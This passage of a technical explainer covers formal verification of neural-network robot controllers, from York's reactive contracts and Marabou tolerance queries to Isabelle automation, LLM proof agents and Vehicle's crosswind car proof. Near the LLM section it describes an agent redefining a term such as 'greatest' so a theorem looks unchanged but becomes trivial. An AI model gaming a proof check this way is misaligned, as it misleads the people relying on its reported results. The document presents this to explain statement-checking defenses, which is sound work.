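Refusals reveal faults that traces alone can miss. Suppose a faulty controller reads both its inputs and then freezes. It never sends a wrong command, and every trace it can produce is also the beginning of a correct controller's trace, so traces alone cannot distinguish it from a correct controller that hasn't sent its output yet. Refusals distinguish the two because, after both inputs, the faulty controller refuses to send any output.

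### A contract in three parts

A process in this theory takes the form of a reactive contract, written

[ precondition ⊢ pericondition | postcondition ].

The precondition states what the process assumes about its starting state and the events it receives. The pericondition describes every moment at which the process is waiting for another one, and the postcondition describes the moment at which it finishes. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024), in *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, write the whole contract as one predicate, which in slightly simplified form is

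ok and precondition ⇒ ok′ and (if wait′ then pericondition, else postcondition).

A specification for an ordinary program, such as one that sorts a list, needs only a precondition and a postcondition because only the final result matters. Robot software may run for as long as the robot is switched on, so most of its requirements concern what it does while running. Foster and colleagues had already used contracts that cover this behaviour in 2018 for conventional state machines, including one for a robot that searches for dangerous chemicals. They proved automatically that this state machine never deadlocks, without limiting its data to a finite set.

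A small example from the 2023 paper shows what the contract of a network looks like. The network has two inputs, and its first layer has two neurons. All the weights are 0.5, and the biases are 0.75 and 0.8. If both inputs are 1, the first neuron returns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.75,

and the second returns 1.80. ReLU changes neither, since both are positive. If these two neurons are the whole network, one round goes as follows.

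| Trace so far | Next event that the network must not refuse |
|---|---|
| nothing | the first input |
| first input 1 | the second input |
| first input 1, second input 1 | first neuron sends 1.75 |
| first input 1, second input 1, first neuron 1.75 | second neuron sends 1.80 |
| first input 1, second input 1, first neuron 1.75, second neuron 1.80 | none: the round is finished |

The first four rows are cases of the pericondition, and the last is a case of the postcondition. The precondition is "true" because the network requires no assumptions and can never enter an endless series of internal steps. In the general contract, variables replace the two 1s, and a function calculates each neuron's result from them. For a deeper network, the trace continues layer by layer.

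A contract of this kind still exposes the results of the hidden layers, which must not be visible to the rest of the software. When Attala wrote the thesis, the theory had no general definition of hiding for reactive contracts, so Attala defined it only for contracts with this pattern.

### Why one order of events is enough

The table fixes a single order, but the CSP model also allows the second input to arrive before the first, and the second neuron to finish before the first. Even this tiny network has four possible orders. A contract that described every order for a realistically sized network would be very hard to work with.

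The order in which neurons finish cannot affect the values they compute, because each neuron sends its result only after receiving all its inputs, and its collator always adds the products in the same sequence. A slow neuron can only delay the others. The order of the network's inputs can cause a deadlock, however, if another component must send the second reading before the first and the network must receive the first one first. A small extra process prevents this by accepting the readings in any order and passing them on in the fixed order.

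The thesis gives evidence that one order of events can represent all the possible orders. FDR confirmed that the network process is deterministic, and that the fixed-order version is equivalent to the parallel version with its events forced into the same order, "for a variety of input and layer sizes". These checks cover only particular finite models. The informal argument makes it very likely that the result holds for every feed-forward network, but a general proof in Isabelle would be stronger evidence than any number of such checks.

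### Which controllers can serve as the specification

A feed-forward network takes in all its inputs, sends all its outputs and starts again with no memory of the previous round. It can therefore replace only a controller that works in the same way. Attala and colleagues call such a controller cyclic and memoryless. A network cannot replace a component that reads one sensor, issues a command and then decides whether to read a second sensor, or one that counts how often something has happened.

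This excludes many ordinary controllers. A PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, for example, needs memory because its integral part adds up all past errors. AnglePID qualifies because, despite its name, it has no integral part. Its derivative part uses the change in the error, which depends on the past, but another component supplies this as an input. An engineer could treat an integral part similarly by keeping the running total outside the network and passing it in as a third input.

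If the software has no suitable component, the engineer has to restructure it to create one. In the original Segway model, the angle calculation was part of one sequential controller. Attala moved it into a separate parallel component and reports that the old and new modules refine each other, so the change did not affect the software's behaviour.

The contract for AnglePID has the same shape as the network's. AnglePID waits for the error, then for the change, and then offers the output P × error + D × change. In the general pattern, any predicate can relate the outputs to the inputs, including one that allows a range of outputs, such as every value from 0.4 to 0.6.

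### Conformance with tolerance ε

Since a trained network only approximates AnglePID, an exact refinement check would fail, so the York group widen the specification first. For each output value v that the original allows, the widened version allows every value from v − ε to v + ε. A network conforms to the specification with tolerance ε if it refines this widened version:

N conforms to S within ε if and only if Approx(ε, S) ⊑ N.

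In the 2025 definition, the user also lists the channels that the tolerance applies to. Everything else must match exactly. With ε = 0.085, a network may send 0.42 where the specification requires 0.5, but it may not send its output before it has both inputs, skip a round or stop responding.

If a specification S is refined in several steps into T, so that S ⊑ T, then any network that conforms to T within ε also conforms to S within ε. This is because T allows nothing that S forbids, which remains true when both are widened by the same amount. An engineer can therefore begin with a loose requirement, refine it until it contains a cyclic memoryless controller, and then replace that controller with a network.

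Conformance is not transitive. If A is within 0.05 of B, and B is within 0.05 of C, then A may be 0.1 away from C. Attala acknowledges this, and also that the method does not compare networks with one another. A team that retrains its network every month should compare each version with the original controller, because small permitted differences between monthly versions can add up to a large one.

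Attala also writes that conformance is not compositional in general, so a component can be within ε of its specification while the whole program is not within ε of its own. Suppose the software switches the motors off whenever a command exceeds 0.9. If the specification's command is 0.88 and the network's is 0.93, they differ by only 0.05, but the robot shuts down under the network's command when it should have kept balancing. A proof about the whole program has to show that the surrounding software does not magnify small differences in this way.

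Repeating the network's own cycle does not cause this problem, because the network has no memory and an error in one round does not affect its calculation in the next. Attala and colleagues use this fact in the 2025 paper to reduce the proof to a single round.

### One inequality

For one round, most of the comparison between the two contracts is the same for every network. Both preconditions are "true". While waiting for inputs, both processes must accept the next input, whatever its value. Once they have all the inputs, both must offer an output, and both finish after sending their outputs. Only the value sent depends on the particular network.

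Attala and colleagues prove this once, for all contracts that follow the two patterns. Their theorem reduces conformance to a single condition: for all inputs, and for all outputs that the specification allows for them, each output of the network differs from the specified one by at most ε. The network's output here includes the scaling before and after. For the Segway, with all values already scaled, the condition is

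|N(e, d) − (P × e + D × d)| ≤ ε for all e and d from 0 to 1.

The remaining question is about one pass through the network and no longer involves traces, refusals or waiting. A neural solver such as Marabou can work on it, even though such solvers cannot represent communicating processes.

For a network as small as the Segway's, pen and paper are enough. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 0.9 and D is 0.1. Where the network's output is positive, the difference between it and the specified output is

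0.0147e − 0.0011d − 0.0144,

which lies between −0.0155 and 0.0003. In the corner where the network returns 0, the specified output is below 0.015. The network therefore conforms to this specification with ε = 0.016, for infinitely many inputs at once. The group's own result of 0.085 is for the constants in their model.

The theorem is most useful when the specification allows exactly one output for each input, as AnglePID does. If a specification allows any output from 0.4 to 0.6, a network that returns 0.5 satisfies it with no tolerance. But the theorem's condition holds only if ε is at least 0.1, because it compares 0.5 with every allowed value, including 0.4 and 0.6. A more serious problem arises if the specification allows no output for some input. There is then nothing to compare the network's output with, so the condition holds automatically for that input. Anyone using the theorem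 should therefore also prove that the specification allows at least one output for every input.

### From the component to the motors

The aim is to reuse proofs about the original software. For the Segway with the conventional AnglePID, Attala and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the software sets the speed of both motors to exactly P times the angle reported by the sensor. They assumed that P is not zero, that all the other control constants are zero, and that the reported angle is between −maxAngle and maxAngle.

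If the network conforms to AnglePID, the same property holds for the neural version, except that the motor speeds may differ from P times the angle by up to a tolerance. Engineers don't have to repeat the reasoning about the sensor events and the main cycle, and if they retrain the network, they only have to check the inequality again.

The tolerance is easy to handle for this property because the other constants are zero, so the motor speed equals AnglePID's output and no later calculation can magnify the error. For other properties, someone would have to work out how an error in the angle component affects the motor speeds.

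Assuming that the other constants are zero also limits how small the tolerance can be, because it makes D zero and the specified output then does not depend on d. In the network from the thesis, however, increasing d from 0 to 1 raises the output by almost 0.099 for most values of e. Any single specified value must be at least about 0.05 from one end of that range, so this network cannot satisfy the property with a tolerance below about 0.05. The 2023 paper leaves the tolerance as the symbol ε, but an engineer would need a number and would have to convert it into motor units. If the commands ran from −100 to 100, for example, a scaled tolerance of 0.085 would be 17 units.

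### The robot outside the proof

Conformance compares the two controllers on the same inputs, but on a real Segway their inputs would soon diverge. A slightly different command leaves the robot at a slightly different angle, which changes the next reading, and after a few seconds the neural version and the original may be in quite different positions. The contracts contain no model of how the robot moves, so they cannot show whether an error of 0.085 is harmless. A closed-loop analysis might show this by treating the neural controller as a conventional controller with a disturbance of at most ε.

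The contracts also leave out time. A trace records the order of events but not when they happen, so a network that took an hour to answer would still conform. RoboChart can express deadlines, and other UTP theories include clocks, continuous motion and probability. In 2024, Attala and colleagues' plans included timed and probabilistic models and more case studies.

The Segway network has only two neurons, so it does not show that the method works for large networks. The theorem places no limit on network size, and the part of the proof about communication does not grow with the network. The inequality becomes harder to prove as the network grows, as it does for every other method that uses a neural solver. The theorem covers fully connected feed-forward networks with ReLU activation. Attala expects other activation functions and convolutional networks to need only minor changes to the model.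 Recurrent networks would need more changes because they have memory.

Networks for perception have no conventional controller to compare them with. For example, no conventional controller recognises pedestrians correctly in every camera image. Attala names verifying perception networks as a separate direction for future work.

Even for control, the method requires an existing controller, which raises the question of why anyone would replace it with a network. The Segway's formula takes two multiplications and one addition, fewer operations than the network. Attala cites aircraft collision avoidance, where a network needed a thousandth of the storage of the table it replaced and ran faster. In such cases the original is a good specification but a poor implementation, so it is worth proving that the network conforms to it. The method is of little use for a network trained to control a robot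 better than the old software did, because it treats every difference as an error, including the improvements.

### Progress since 2025

In 2025, the tool produced the IsaCircus text automatically, but the automatic translation from IsaCircus to Isabelle/UTP predicates was still in progress. The contracts came from the general patterns, and people still had to complete some steps between the diagram and the final theorem by hand.

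The group's later work has concentrated on the software as a whole. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) connects RoboChart to the structured safety arguments that regulators and customers expect for dangerous machinery. An engineer writes requirements in a restricted form of English. The tools turn these into formal claims, send each claim to FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM or Isabelle, and insert the result into the safety argument. When the software changes, the tools can repeat the checks automatically. For Isabelle, Yan and colleagues use a description of state machines that is simpler than reactive contracts. It still allows real numbers and comes with an automated method for proving that a machine cannot deadlock.

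In July 2026, Fang Yan presented a further paper, on automated assume-guarantee reasoning about RoboChart models in Isabelle, at a theorem-proving conference in Lisbon, according to the York group's website (RoboStar, 2026). In this style of proof, each component has a guarantee that holds as long as the other components meet certain assumptions, and the proof for the whole system combines these guarantees. A tolerance on a network's output is a natural guarantee of this kind. The proof for the rest of the software could then assume only that the output is within ε of the specified value, and would have to handle cases like the motor cut-off at 0.9 explicitly.

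## How much of such a proof can be automated?

The York method requires proof that the software communicates as specified and that the network's output stays close to the specified output. Isabelle's own automation suits the first proof, and a solver for neural networks suits the second. Since 2025, language models have become good at writing the parts of a proof that used to need a person.

### Cutting the inequality into boxes

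For the Segway, the network's output N(e, d) must stay within ε of P × e + D × d for all e and d from 0 to 1.

In 2023, Attala and colleagues chose Marabou because it had been twice as fast as 13 other tools on their test properties. In their method, Marabou searches for an input within fixed bounds for which the network's output is above or below a fixed number. But the specified output changes with the inputs e and d, so they divided the square of possible inputs into small boxes and compared the network's output with constants on each box.

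Let F(x) be the specified output for an input pair x = (e, d), and suppose that F never falls when e or d rises. On a box with lowest corner lo and highest corner hi, F then stays between F(lo) and F(hi). In the 2025 version, Attala and colleagues ask Marabou whether any x in the box satisfies

N(x) ≥ F(lo) + ε + δ or N(x) ≤ F(hi) − ε − δ.

If there is no such x, then every x in the box satisfies

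N(x) < F(lo) + ε + δ ≤ F(x) + ε + δ,
N(x) > F(hi) − ε − δ ≥ F(x) − ε − δ.

The network is therefore within ε + δ of the specification everywhere in the box. If this works for every box, the bound holds for every real input.

The queries include the small number δ because a violation means a difference greater than ε, while Marabou accepts only "at least" and "at most" constraints. Attala and colleagues used ε = 0.085 and δ = 0.000001, with 100 intervals. Strictly, these queries prove a tolerance of 0.085001, but the paper's theorem concludes 0.085. The gap has no practical importance, and leaving δ out of the queries would close it.

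The illustrative constants are again P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, and e and d both run from 0.5 to 0.51. Over this box, the specified output runs from 0.5 to 0.51 and the network's from about 0.492 to 0.503. With ε = 0.085, Marabou searches for outputs of at least 0.585 or at most 0.425 and finds none. With ε = 0.015, it searches for outputs of at most 0.495 and finds one at the lowest corner, where the network returns 0.492. The specified output there is 0.5, so the difference is 0.008, which is within ε. The violation is a false alarm because the check compares the network's output at the lowest corner with the specified output at the highest.

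Attala suggests retraining the network on the counterexamples that Marabou returns. An engineer should first calculate the actual difference at each counterexample, because retraining cannot fix a box that is too large.

A query can succeed only if F(hi) − F(lo) is less than 2(ε + δ). Otherwise the two forbidden ranges meet and every possible output counts as a violation. A smaller ε therefore needs smaller boxes. With the illustrative constants, ε = 0.085 needs at least six intervals per input, so 100 is well above the minimum. This network differs from the formula by at most 0.0155, and with 100 intervals per input the method can prove a tolerance of about 0.026. Proving a tolerance of 0.017 would take about 670 intervals per input, or some 450,000 boxes.

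### How many queries?

Two inputs, e and d, with 100 intervals each make 10,000 boxes. The 2025 paper gives neither the number of queries nor the running time. It mentions one query "for every interval", and its formula uses the same index for an input and its interval, so it could mean 100 queries or 10,000. If each query paired an interval of e with the interval of d that has the same index, 100 queries would cover only the boxes along the diagonal, which is 1% of the square. The 2023 paper explicitly requires a condition for every pair of intervals. Even 10,000 queries would take little computation for a network with two neurons. The group's repository, *robochart ann components*, includes the Marabou files for the proof.

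The 2023 paper has a different problem, because it swaps F(hi) and F(lo) in its bounds. Its conditions rule out outputs that are at least F(hi) + ε or at most F(lo) − ε. In the box above, with ε = 0.085, this allows the network to return 0.594 at the lowest corner, where the specification requires 0.5. The difference is 0.094, which exceeds the tolerance. The conditions therefore prove only a tolerance of ε plus the amount by which F varies across a box. That variation is about 0.01 with 100 intervals, but it would be 0.1 with ten, which is more than ε.

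The error appears in the line-by-line derivation of the conditions in Attala's thesis. One step replaces F(x) with its value at a corner of the box and incorrectly treats the new condition as equivalent to the old one. The thesis also states the final result with F(lo) + ε where the derivation has F(hi) + ε. The 2025 version corrects the bounds. Isabelle's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, which is a good reason to prove the hand-over to the solver in Isabelle as well.

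The number of boxes, like the number of grid points, grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so five inputs with 100 intervals each make ten billion boxes. Unlike grid points, the boxes cover every real input. A tool can also start with a few large boxes and split only those that fail.

For the Segway, the boxes aren't necessary at all. Since e and d are never negative, ReLU(e) = e and ReLU(d) = d, so a ReLU network can pass both inputs unchanged to its last layer. The difference

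N(e, d) − P × e − D × d

is then the output of a slightly larger ReLU network, and two queries over the whole square settle whether it can reach ε + δ or −ε − δ. Marabou can handle such a network efficiently, since *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a component that recognises connections that skip layers. The same trick works for any specification with linear pieces, however many inputs it has. Boxes are useful for curved specifications, such as one that multiplies two readings together.

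### Calculating contracts

Proving that the network's process waits, answers and repeats correctly involves reasoning about reactive contracts, and much of this work is calculation. Foster and colleagues proved theorems in Isabelle for symbolic evaluation, which calculates a program's contract from the contracts of its parts while leaving the data as variables.

Suppose a program runs P and then Q. It is waiting if P is waiting, or if P has finished and Q is waiting. It has finished if P has finished and Q has finished after it. For a component that reads a value e and then sends 2e, these rules give two waiting cases and one final case:

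| Trace so far | Condition |
|---|---|
| nothing | waiting, and must accept any e |
| input e | waiting, and must offer 2e |
| input e, output 2e | finished |

Isabelle can apply such rules automatically and never has to replace e by a number.

No fixed number of these steps covers every round of a loop, so a proof about a loop needs induction. Foster and colleagues also proved an induction theorem that reduces a claim about a loop to a claim about one round. For deadlock freedom, Isabelle can often finish the proof automatically, but harder claims may first need a stronger invariant.

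After these calculations, what remains of a refinement claim is a set of implications about lists, sets and numbers.

### Sledgehammer

Isabelle users often try to prove the remaining goals with Sledgehammer. This tool selects facts from Isabelle's library that look relevant to the goal, translates them and the goal into the languages of several external automatic provers, and runs these provers at the same time. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer looks for an Isabelle proof from the facts that prover used. The kernel checks this proof like any other.

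Sledgehammer is good at finding short arguments from known facts, which saves the user from searching a large library. It is much weaker at goals that require induction or long calculations, and a network with thousands of weights involves a long calculation. In 2025, Attala and colleagues proposed connecting the neural network solver Marabou to Isabelle through Sledgehammer, so that users could call it from inside a proof. Certificates would let Isabelle reconstruct the solver's reasoning.

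### Arithmetic inside the prover

Isabelle also has procedures for real arithmetic. The one for linear inequalities removes variables one at a time. To remove x, it pairs every lower bound on x with every upper bound and infers that the lower is at most the upper. From 3 ≤ x and x ≤ y, for example, it obtains 3 ≤ y. If it obtains a false inequality, such as 3 ≤ 2, the original inequalities contradict each other.

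This can produce many inequalities. Ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds on x lead to 100 new inequalities. If half of these bound the next variable from below and half from above, removing that variable leads to 2,500, and removing a third variable with the same even split leads to more than 1.5 million. Each undecided ReLU neuron also doubles the number of goals. The Segway's two neurons make at most four cases, which a prover can easily handle without Marabou.

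Quantifier elimination goes further. It replaces a statement containing "for all x" or "there exists an x" with an equivalent one that doesn't mention x. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. For a network with one neuron, the statement

for all x from 0 to 1, ReLU(ax + b) ≤ c

becomes "0 ≤ c, b ≤ c and a + b ≤ c". This is the general theorem about one-neuron networks from the first section, and an algorithm can now derive it without help. A neural solver cannot, because it needs actual numbers for a and b. Quantifier elimination could likewise calculate which values of P and D are compatible with a given tolerance.

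Tarski's decidability result relies on this method. The method's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables n, so it can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for three variables and more than 10¹⁹ for six. A network with a hundred neurons has at least a hundred intermediate values, so the general procedure is useful only for small formulas.

### Bounds for smooth functions

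For exponentials, provers have tactics based on interval arithmetic, such as `approximation` in Isabelle and `interval` in Rocq. These tactics calculate with fractions or limited-precision numbers, round each bound outwards, and split the input range into smaller pieces if the first bounds are too loose. They can prove strict inequalities about sigmoid networks, which neither linear arithmetic nor Tarski's procedure covers.

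The bounds that interval arithmetic computes depend on how the user writes the function. For x from 0 to 2, the sigmoid eˣ / (1 + eˣ) has a numerator between 1 and 7.39 and a denominator between 2 and 8.39. Interval arithmetic treats these ranges as independent and obtains an upper bound of 3.69, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. In the equivalent formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), x appears only once, so the upper bound is 0.881, the true maximum to three decimal places.

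In *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025) proved in Isabelle that the two formulas are equal, so a user can switch between them in one step. They also proved a formula for all the sigmoid's derivatives, and that the sigmoid always increases, so its smallest and largest values on an interval are at the ends. The first derivative is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which is never more than 1/4. A change in a sigmoid neuron's weighted sum therefore changes its output by at most a quarter as much. For example, a change of 0.1 in the sum changes the output by at most 0.025. A proof about a tolerance can use this bound directly.

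### Networks as Isabelle definitions

A user can also encode the whole network in Isabelle, as Brucker and Stell do for trained networks. According to Attala and colleagues, Brucker and Stell use two encodings, the textbook graph of neurons with weighted connections and a list of layers that follows the way TensorFlow stores a network. With both encodings in one logic, a user can prove that converting a network between file formats does not change what it computes, a claim that cannot be stated in Marabou.

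Their work covers networks, mainly for classification, but not the surrounding software. Attala's thesis suggests combining the two approaches. The York theorem would still reduce conformance to the inequality, and Isabelle would then prove the inequality about the imported network. This would avoid the restriction to fixed input ranges that comes with using Marabou.

Proofs about larger networks are harder to automate. In Isabelle, such a proof must calculate bounds before it splits on phases, as the neural solvers do. Isabelle can do these calculations, but it derives each step from the rules of its logic, so it will usually be much slower than a solver written for speed.

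Bryant and colleagues used Isabelle to prove the universal approximation theorem, a claim about networks in general. Their version states that for every continuous function f on an interval [a, b] and every ε > 0, some network with one input and one hidden layer stays within ε of f on that interval. It applies to any bounded activation function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞.

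The proof constructs the network by adding many steep sigmoids. Each behaves almost like a step from 0 to 1, so together they can form an approximate staircase. The steps are equally spaced, and each is scaled to match the change in f between neighbouring points. The proof then bounds two errors, one from steps that aren't perfectly sharp and one from the change in f within a single step. For f(x) = x on [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, this construction uses 102 neurons. A single ReLU neuron computes the same function exactly, so the construction is a poor way to design a small controller.

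ReLU does not tend to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x ≥ 1, so two ReLU neurons can replace each sigmoid. Bryant and colleagues remark that a network can therefore "learn" f, but they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Verifying a trained controller still requires proving bounds for its actual weights.

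### Proofs written by language models

All these tools stop when a proof needs a new idea, such as an intermediate lemma or a stronger invariant. Language models can now often supply that idea. The table lists some results for proofs about software and related theory, including three older systems listed by Kan.

| Year | System or study | Goals | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ASTactic | 13,137 in Rocq | 12% |
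| 2024 | PALM | 10,842 in Rocq | 40% |
| 2025 | Rango | 10,396 in Rocq | 32% |
| February 2026 | AutoReal-Prover | 660 from seL4, in Isabelle | 52% |
| March 2026 | He and colleagues | seL4 benchmark, in Isabelle | up to 77.6% |
| July 2026 | Kan | 217 about Rust's standard library, in Rocq | 100% |

The goals differ from row to row, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The one fairly direct comparison is on a 318-theorem library about regular languages. Earlier systems had proved barely one in eight of the theorems, and Kan's agent proved them all.

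*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes AutoReal-Prover, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It had up to 256 attempts at each theorem. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27% of the theorems in a different sample. AutoReal-Prover also proved 54% of the theorems from several other Isabelle projects.

Kan used a general coding agent, Claude Code, without any special training in Rocq. The agent received a whole lemma and chose its own approach. Rocq checked each attempt and returned the failing step and the open goal, and the agent could try up to thirty times. Automatic checks rejected proofs that were incomplete, added an axiom or changed the lemma. In earlier systems, the model had to follow a fixed procedure, such as predicting one tactic at a time, and Kan concludes that this held the models back.

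Progress in Lean was similarly fast. In February 2026, *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 500 proof tasks from real software projects. Systems trained for mathematics did poorly on them, especially when a proof depended on many definitions elsewhere in the project. Eight months later, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested general coding agents on 100 of these tasks. Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 without special tools. With Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and an independent review, they all solved 100. Most of these runs cost between $60 and $160 for the whole set, or roughly a dollar per theorem.

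The software around the model greatly affected the score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode, another agent program. Scores were also lower under a stricter rule that allows only Lean's standard axioms, partly because some projects contain lemmas that depend on unproved placeholders. Under that rule, the agents that had reached 93 or more scored between 82 and 96.

Some of the success may come from memory, since the original proofs are public and may have been in the training data. Lwin hid the reference proofs from the agents while they worked, but points out that the models could still have seen them in training. Kan's 72 lemmas from the unfinished Lean version of Iris are better evidence because nobody had yet ported them to Lean, although the original Rocq proofs were available as a guide.

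Agents can also produce new proof tools. In Lwin's tests, an agent using GPT-6 Astra wrote a quantifier-elimination procedure for the real numbers, and for other number systems that obey the same algebraic laws, and proved it correct in about 1,500 lines of Lean. A separate proof checker accepted the proof. The agent did work that used to take experts a long time, though the proof doesn't make the procedure fast.

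### Whole programs

Proving a lemma that someone has already stated is easier than organising an entire verified program. In *Vero*, a benchmark from August 2026, agents write both the code and the proofs for whole projects. *Vero* reports that the strongest agent satisfied more than 80% of the individual specifications but failed to find the invariants that several parts of a project share, build reusable lemmas, or keep the whole project consistent. Robot software depends on such shared invariants, because a proof about one component usually assumes something about the others.

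The test was hard partly because the agents had to write the programs too. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of this kind on which models passed only 27% of the Lean tasks when it was released. In *WybeCoder* (2026), automatic solvers handled routine goals and a language model working in Lean attempted the rest. With a small computing budget, this combination raised the success rate on one benchmark from 15% to 55%.

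Another of Lwin's agents completed a proof about a logical system in 28,600 lines of Lean across 233 files, but people gave it strategic advice and restarted it after technical failures. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had described a proving system that nearly saturated the existing benchmarks. The paper also introduced a harder benchmark based on programs translated from Rust.

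### What this changes for neural controllers

Language models have considerably weakened the old trade-off between automation and expressiveness for the communication part of a York-style proof. This part uses definitions, library lemmas and induction, much like the software proofs that agents now complete for about a dollar each. However, these studies report no success rate for Isabelle/UTP. Its library is smaller and less familiar than Lean's or Iris's, so an agent might need more attempts or more guidance.

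The inequality about the network, by contrast, needs little insight but a huge amount of calculation, and a language model cannot write out 2¹⁰⁰ cases. It could instead write a program that calculates bounds for ReLU networks, prove that program correct once, and run it on each new network. The quantifier-elimination result makes this look realistic. But the program would be hard to run quickly, because Lwin's strict rule excludes Lean's shortcut of executing compiled code outside the kernel. Calling Marabou remains the practical choice for all but small networks.

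Agents also make it more important to check what a theorem states. Lwin gives the example of "greatest", which in Lean means that a number belongs to a set and nothing in the set is larger. If an agent redefines the word to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem looks unchanged but becomes much easier to prove. Lean accepts the proof because it correctly proves the new statement. Lwin's framework therefore compares each statement with the original, rejects definitions that change its meaning, and gives the result to a second agent that has not seen the first one's work.

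Someone still has to write the statement that these checks protect, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that this takes expertise in programming, specification and theorem proving. Its pipeline automatically produced 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs, but it started from competitive programming problems, which already describe the required output precisely. A Segway has no such description, so an engineer has to decide which conventional controller to use as the specification, whether the sensor readings stay within the assumed range, and whether an error of 0.085 is small enough for a person to ride safely.

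## How can a proof cover unlimited time?

The York group's proofs hold for any number of control cycles, but they leave out the robot's motion. Reachability tools include the motion, but most stop after a fixed number of steps. Proving that a moving system stays safe forever usually takes an inductive invariant, which has to be checked against the plant and the network together. Few tools can do this, because neural solvers can't represent most plants and theorem provers are slow with networks. According to *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons.

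The compositional method divides the work. Someone first chooses a property ψ (the Greek letter psi) of the network alone. The proof then has two halves:

ψ(N) is true, and
for every function f, if ψ(f) is true, then the system W(S(f)) is safe.

As before, N is the network, S is the software that contains it, and W is the model of the physical world. A neural solver proves the first half, which concerns one pass through the network. A theorem prover checks the second half, which doesn't involve the network's weights. Substituting N for f then proves that the whole system is safe. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the first half.

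For the water tank, ψ can be the condition from the first section, that f(x) ≥ 5x − 4.5 for every x from 0 to 1. If the function that controls the drain satisfies ψ, the tank never overflows.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues use the method on the car from the first section, which must stay on a straight road in a shifting wind. The equations appear in Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*. The road extends 3 units to each side of its centre line. Four numbers make up the state: the wind speed w, the car's sideways position p, its sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. In each step they change to

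w′ = w + wind change
p′ = p + v + w′
s′ = p′ + sensor error
v′ = v + N(s′, s).

The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor error is at most 0.25 in either direction. The network receives only the current and previous readings.

The property ψ is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

The difference s′ − s is roughly how far the car has just moved sideways. If nothing changes, it will move about as far again and end up near s′ + (s′ − s) = 2s′ − s. The network's correction must bring this predicted position to within 1.25 of the centre. For example, if the readings are 1 and then 2, the prediction is 3, so the network must return a value between −4.25 and −1.75.

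To prove that ψ keeps the car on the road, let e and e′ be the sensor errors at the positions p and p′, so that s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′. Let d be the next change in the wind. The next position is

p″ = p′ + v′ + w′ + d = p′ + v + N(s′, s) + w′ + d.

Since the car has just moved from p to p′, v + w′ equals p′ − p. This gives

p″ = 2p′ − p + N(s′, s) + d.

Replacing each position by its reading minus the error gives

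p″ = d − 2e′ + e + (N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s).

The first three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and ψ keeps the bracket below 1.25. Their sum is less than 3 in size, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind and a reading of 0, the first step moves it by at most 1, so by induction it never leaves the road.

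These numbers leave no margin. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the same sum would be 3.15 and the proof would fail. Engineers would then have to lower the 1.25 in ψ to 1.1 and extend the range of readings to 3.3.

This ψ is also a conformance claim like those in the York method, because it requires the network to stay within 1.25 of the simple controller s − 2s′. The second half of the proof shows that this tolerance is harmless, whereas the York contracts could not show whether theirs was harmless to the moving robot.

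### From metres to solver queries

The solver can't use ψ in this form, because the network expects inputs between 0 and 1. The software therefore converts each reading s to (s + 4)/8, which turns the range from −3.25 to 3.25 into 0.09375 to 0.90625. Let x₀ be the current scaled reading, x₁ the previous one and y the output. Marabou then has to rule out two cases:

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75
16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

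A reader couldn't tell from these numbers that they concern a road, and it would be easy to get one wrong. Vehicle, a specification language with a compiler, generates them from ψ, which is written in metres. It can also turn ψ into a training penalty that falls as the network comes closer to satisfying ψ. For the second half of the proof, it exports ψ to a theorem prover.

Vehicle originally exported only to Agda. Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the industrial prover Imandra, and proved the crosswind car safe in all four. They report an average of 775 lines of supporting code per prover, but the counts in their table average about 870, even excluding Isabelle's existing library of number arrays. Isabelle needed only 178 new lines. Each prover also required between 720 and 981 lines inside Vehicle. Adding a prover therefore takes much less code than Vehicle's connections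 to training libraries and neural solvers, which total about 64,000 lines.

In Isabelle, ψ becomes the assumption of a locale, a context whose theorems hold for any controller that satisfies the assumption. This is exactly the second half of the method. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ becomes an axiom about an unspecified function, and the prover relies on Marabou to establish that the axiom is true. The Rocq file printed with the paper is missing a pair of brackets, so it computes s + 4/8 instead of (s + 4)/8, and the prover cannot detect this mistake.

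### Doses of an antibiotic

The crosswind model moves in discrete steps, but Daggitt and colleagues also verified a device whose plant changes continuously, a pump that gives the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. Its network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, calculates the next dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit, however many doses the patient receives.

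At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes a concentration of

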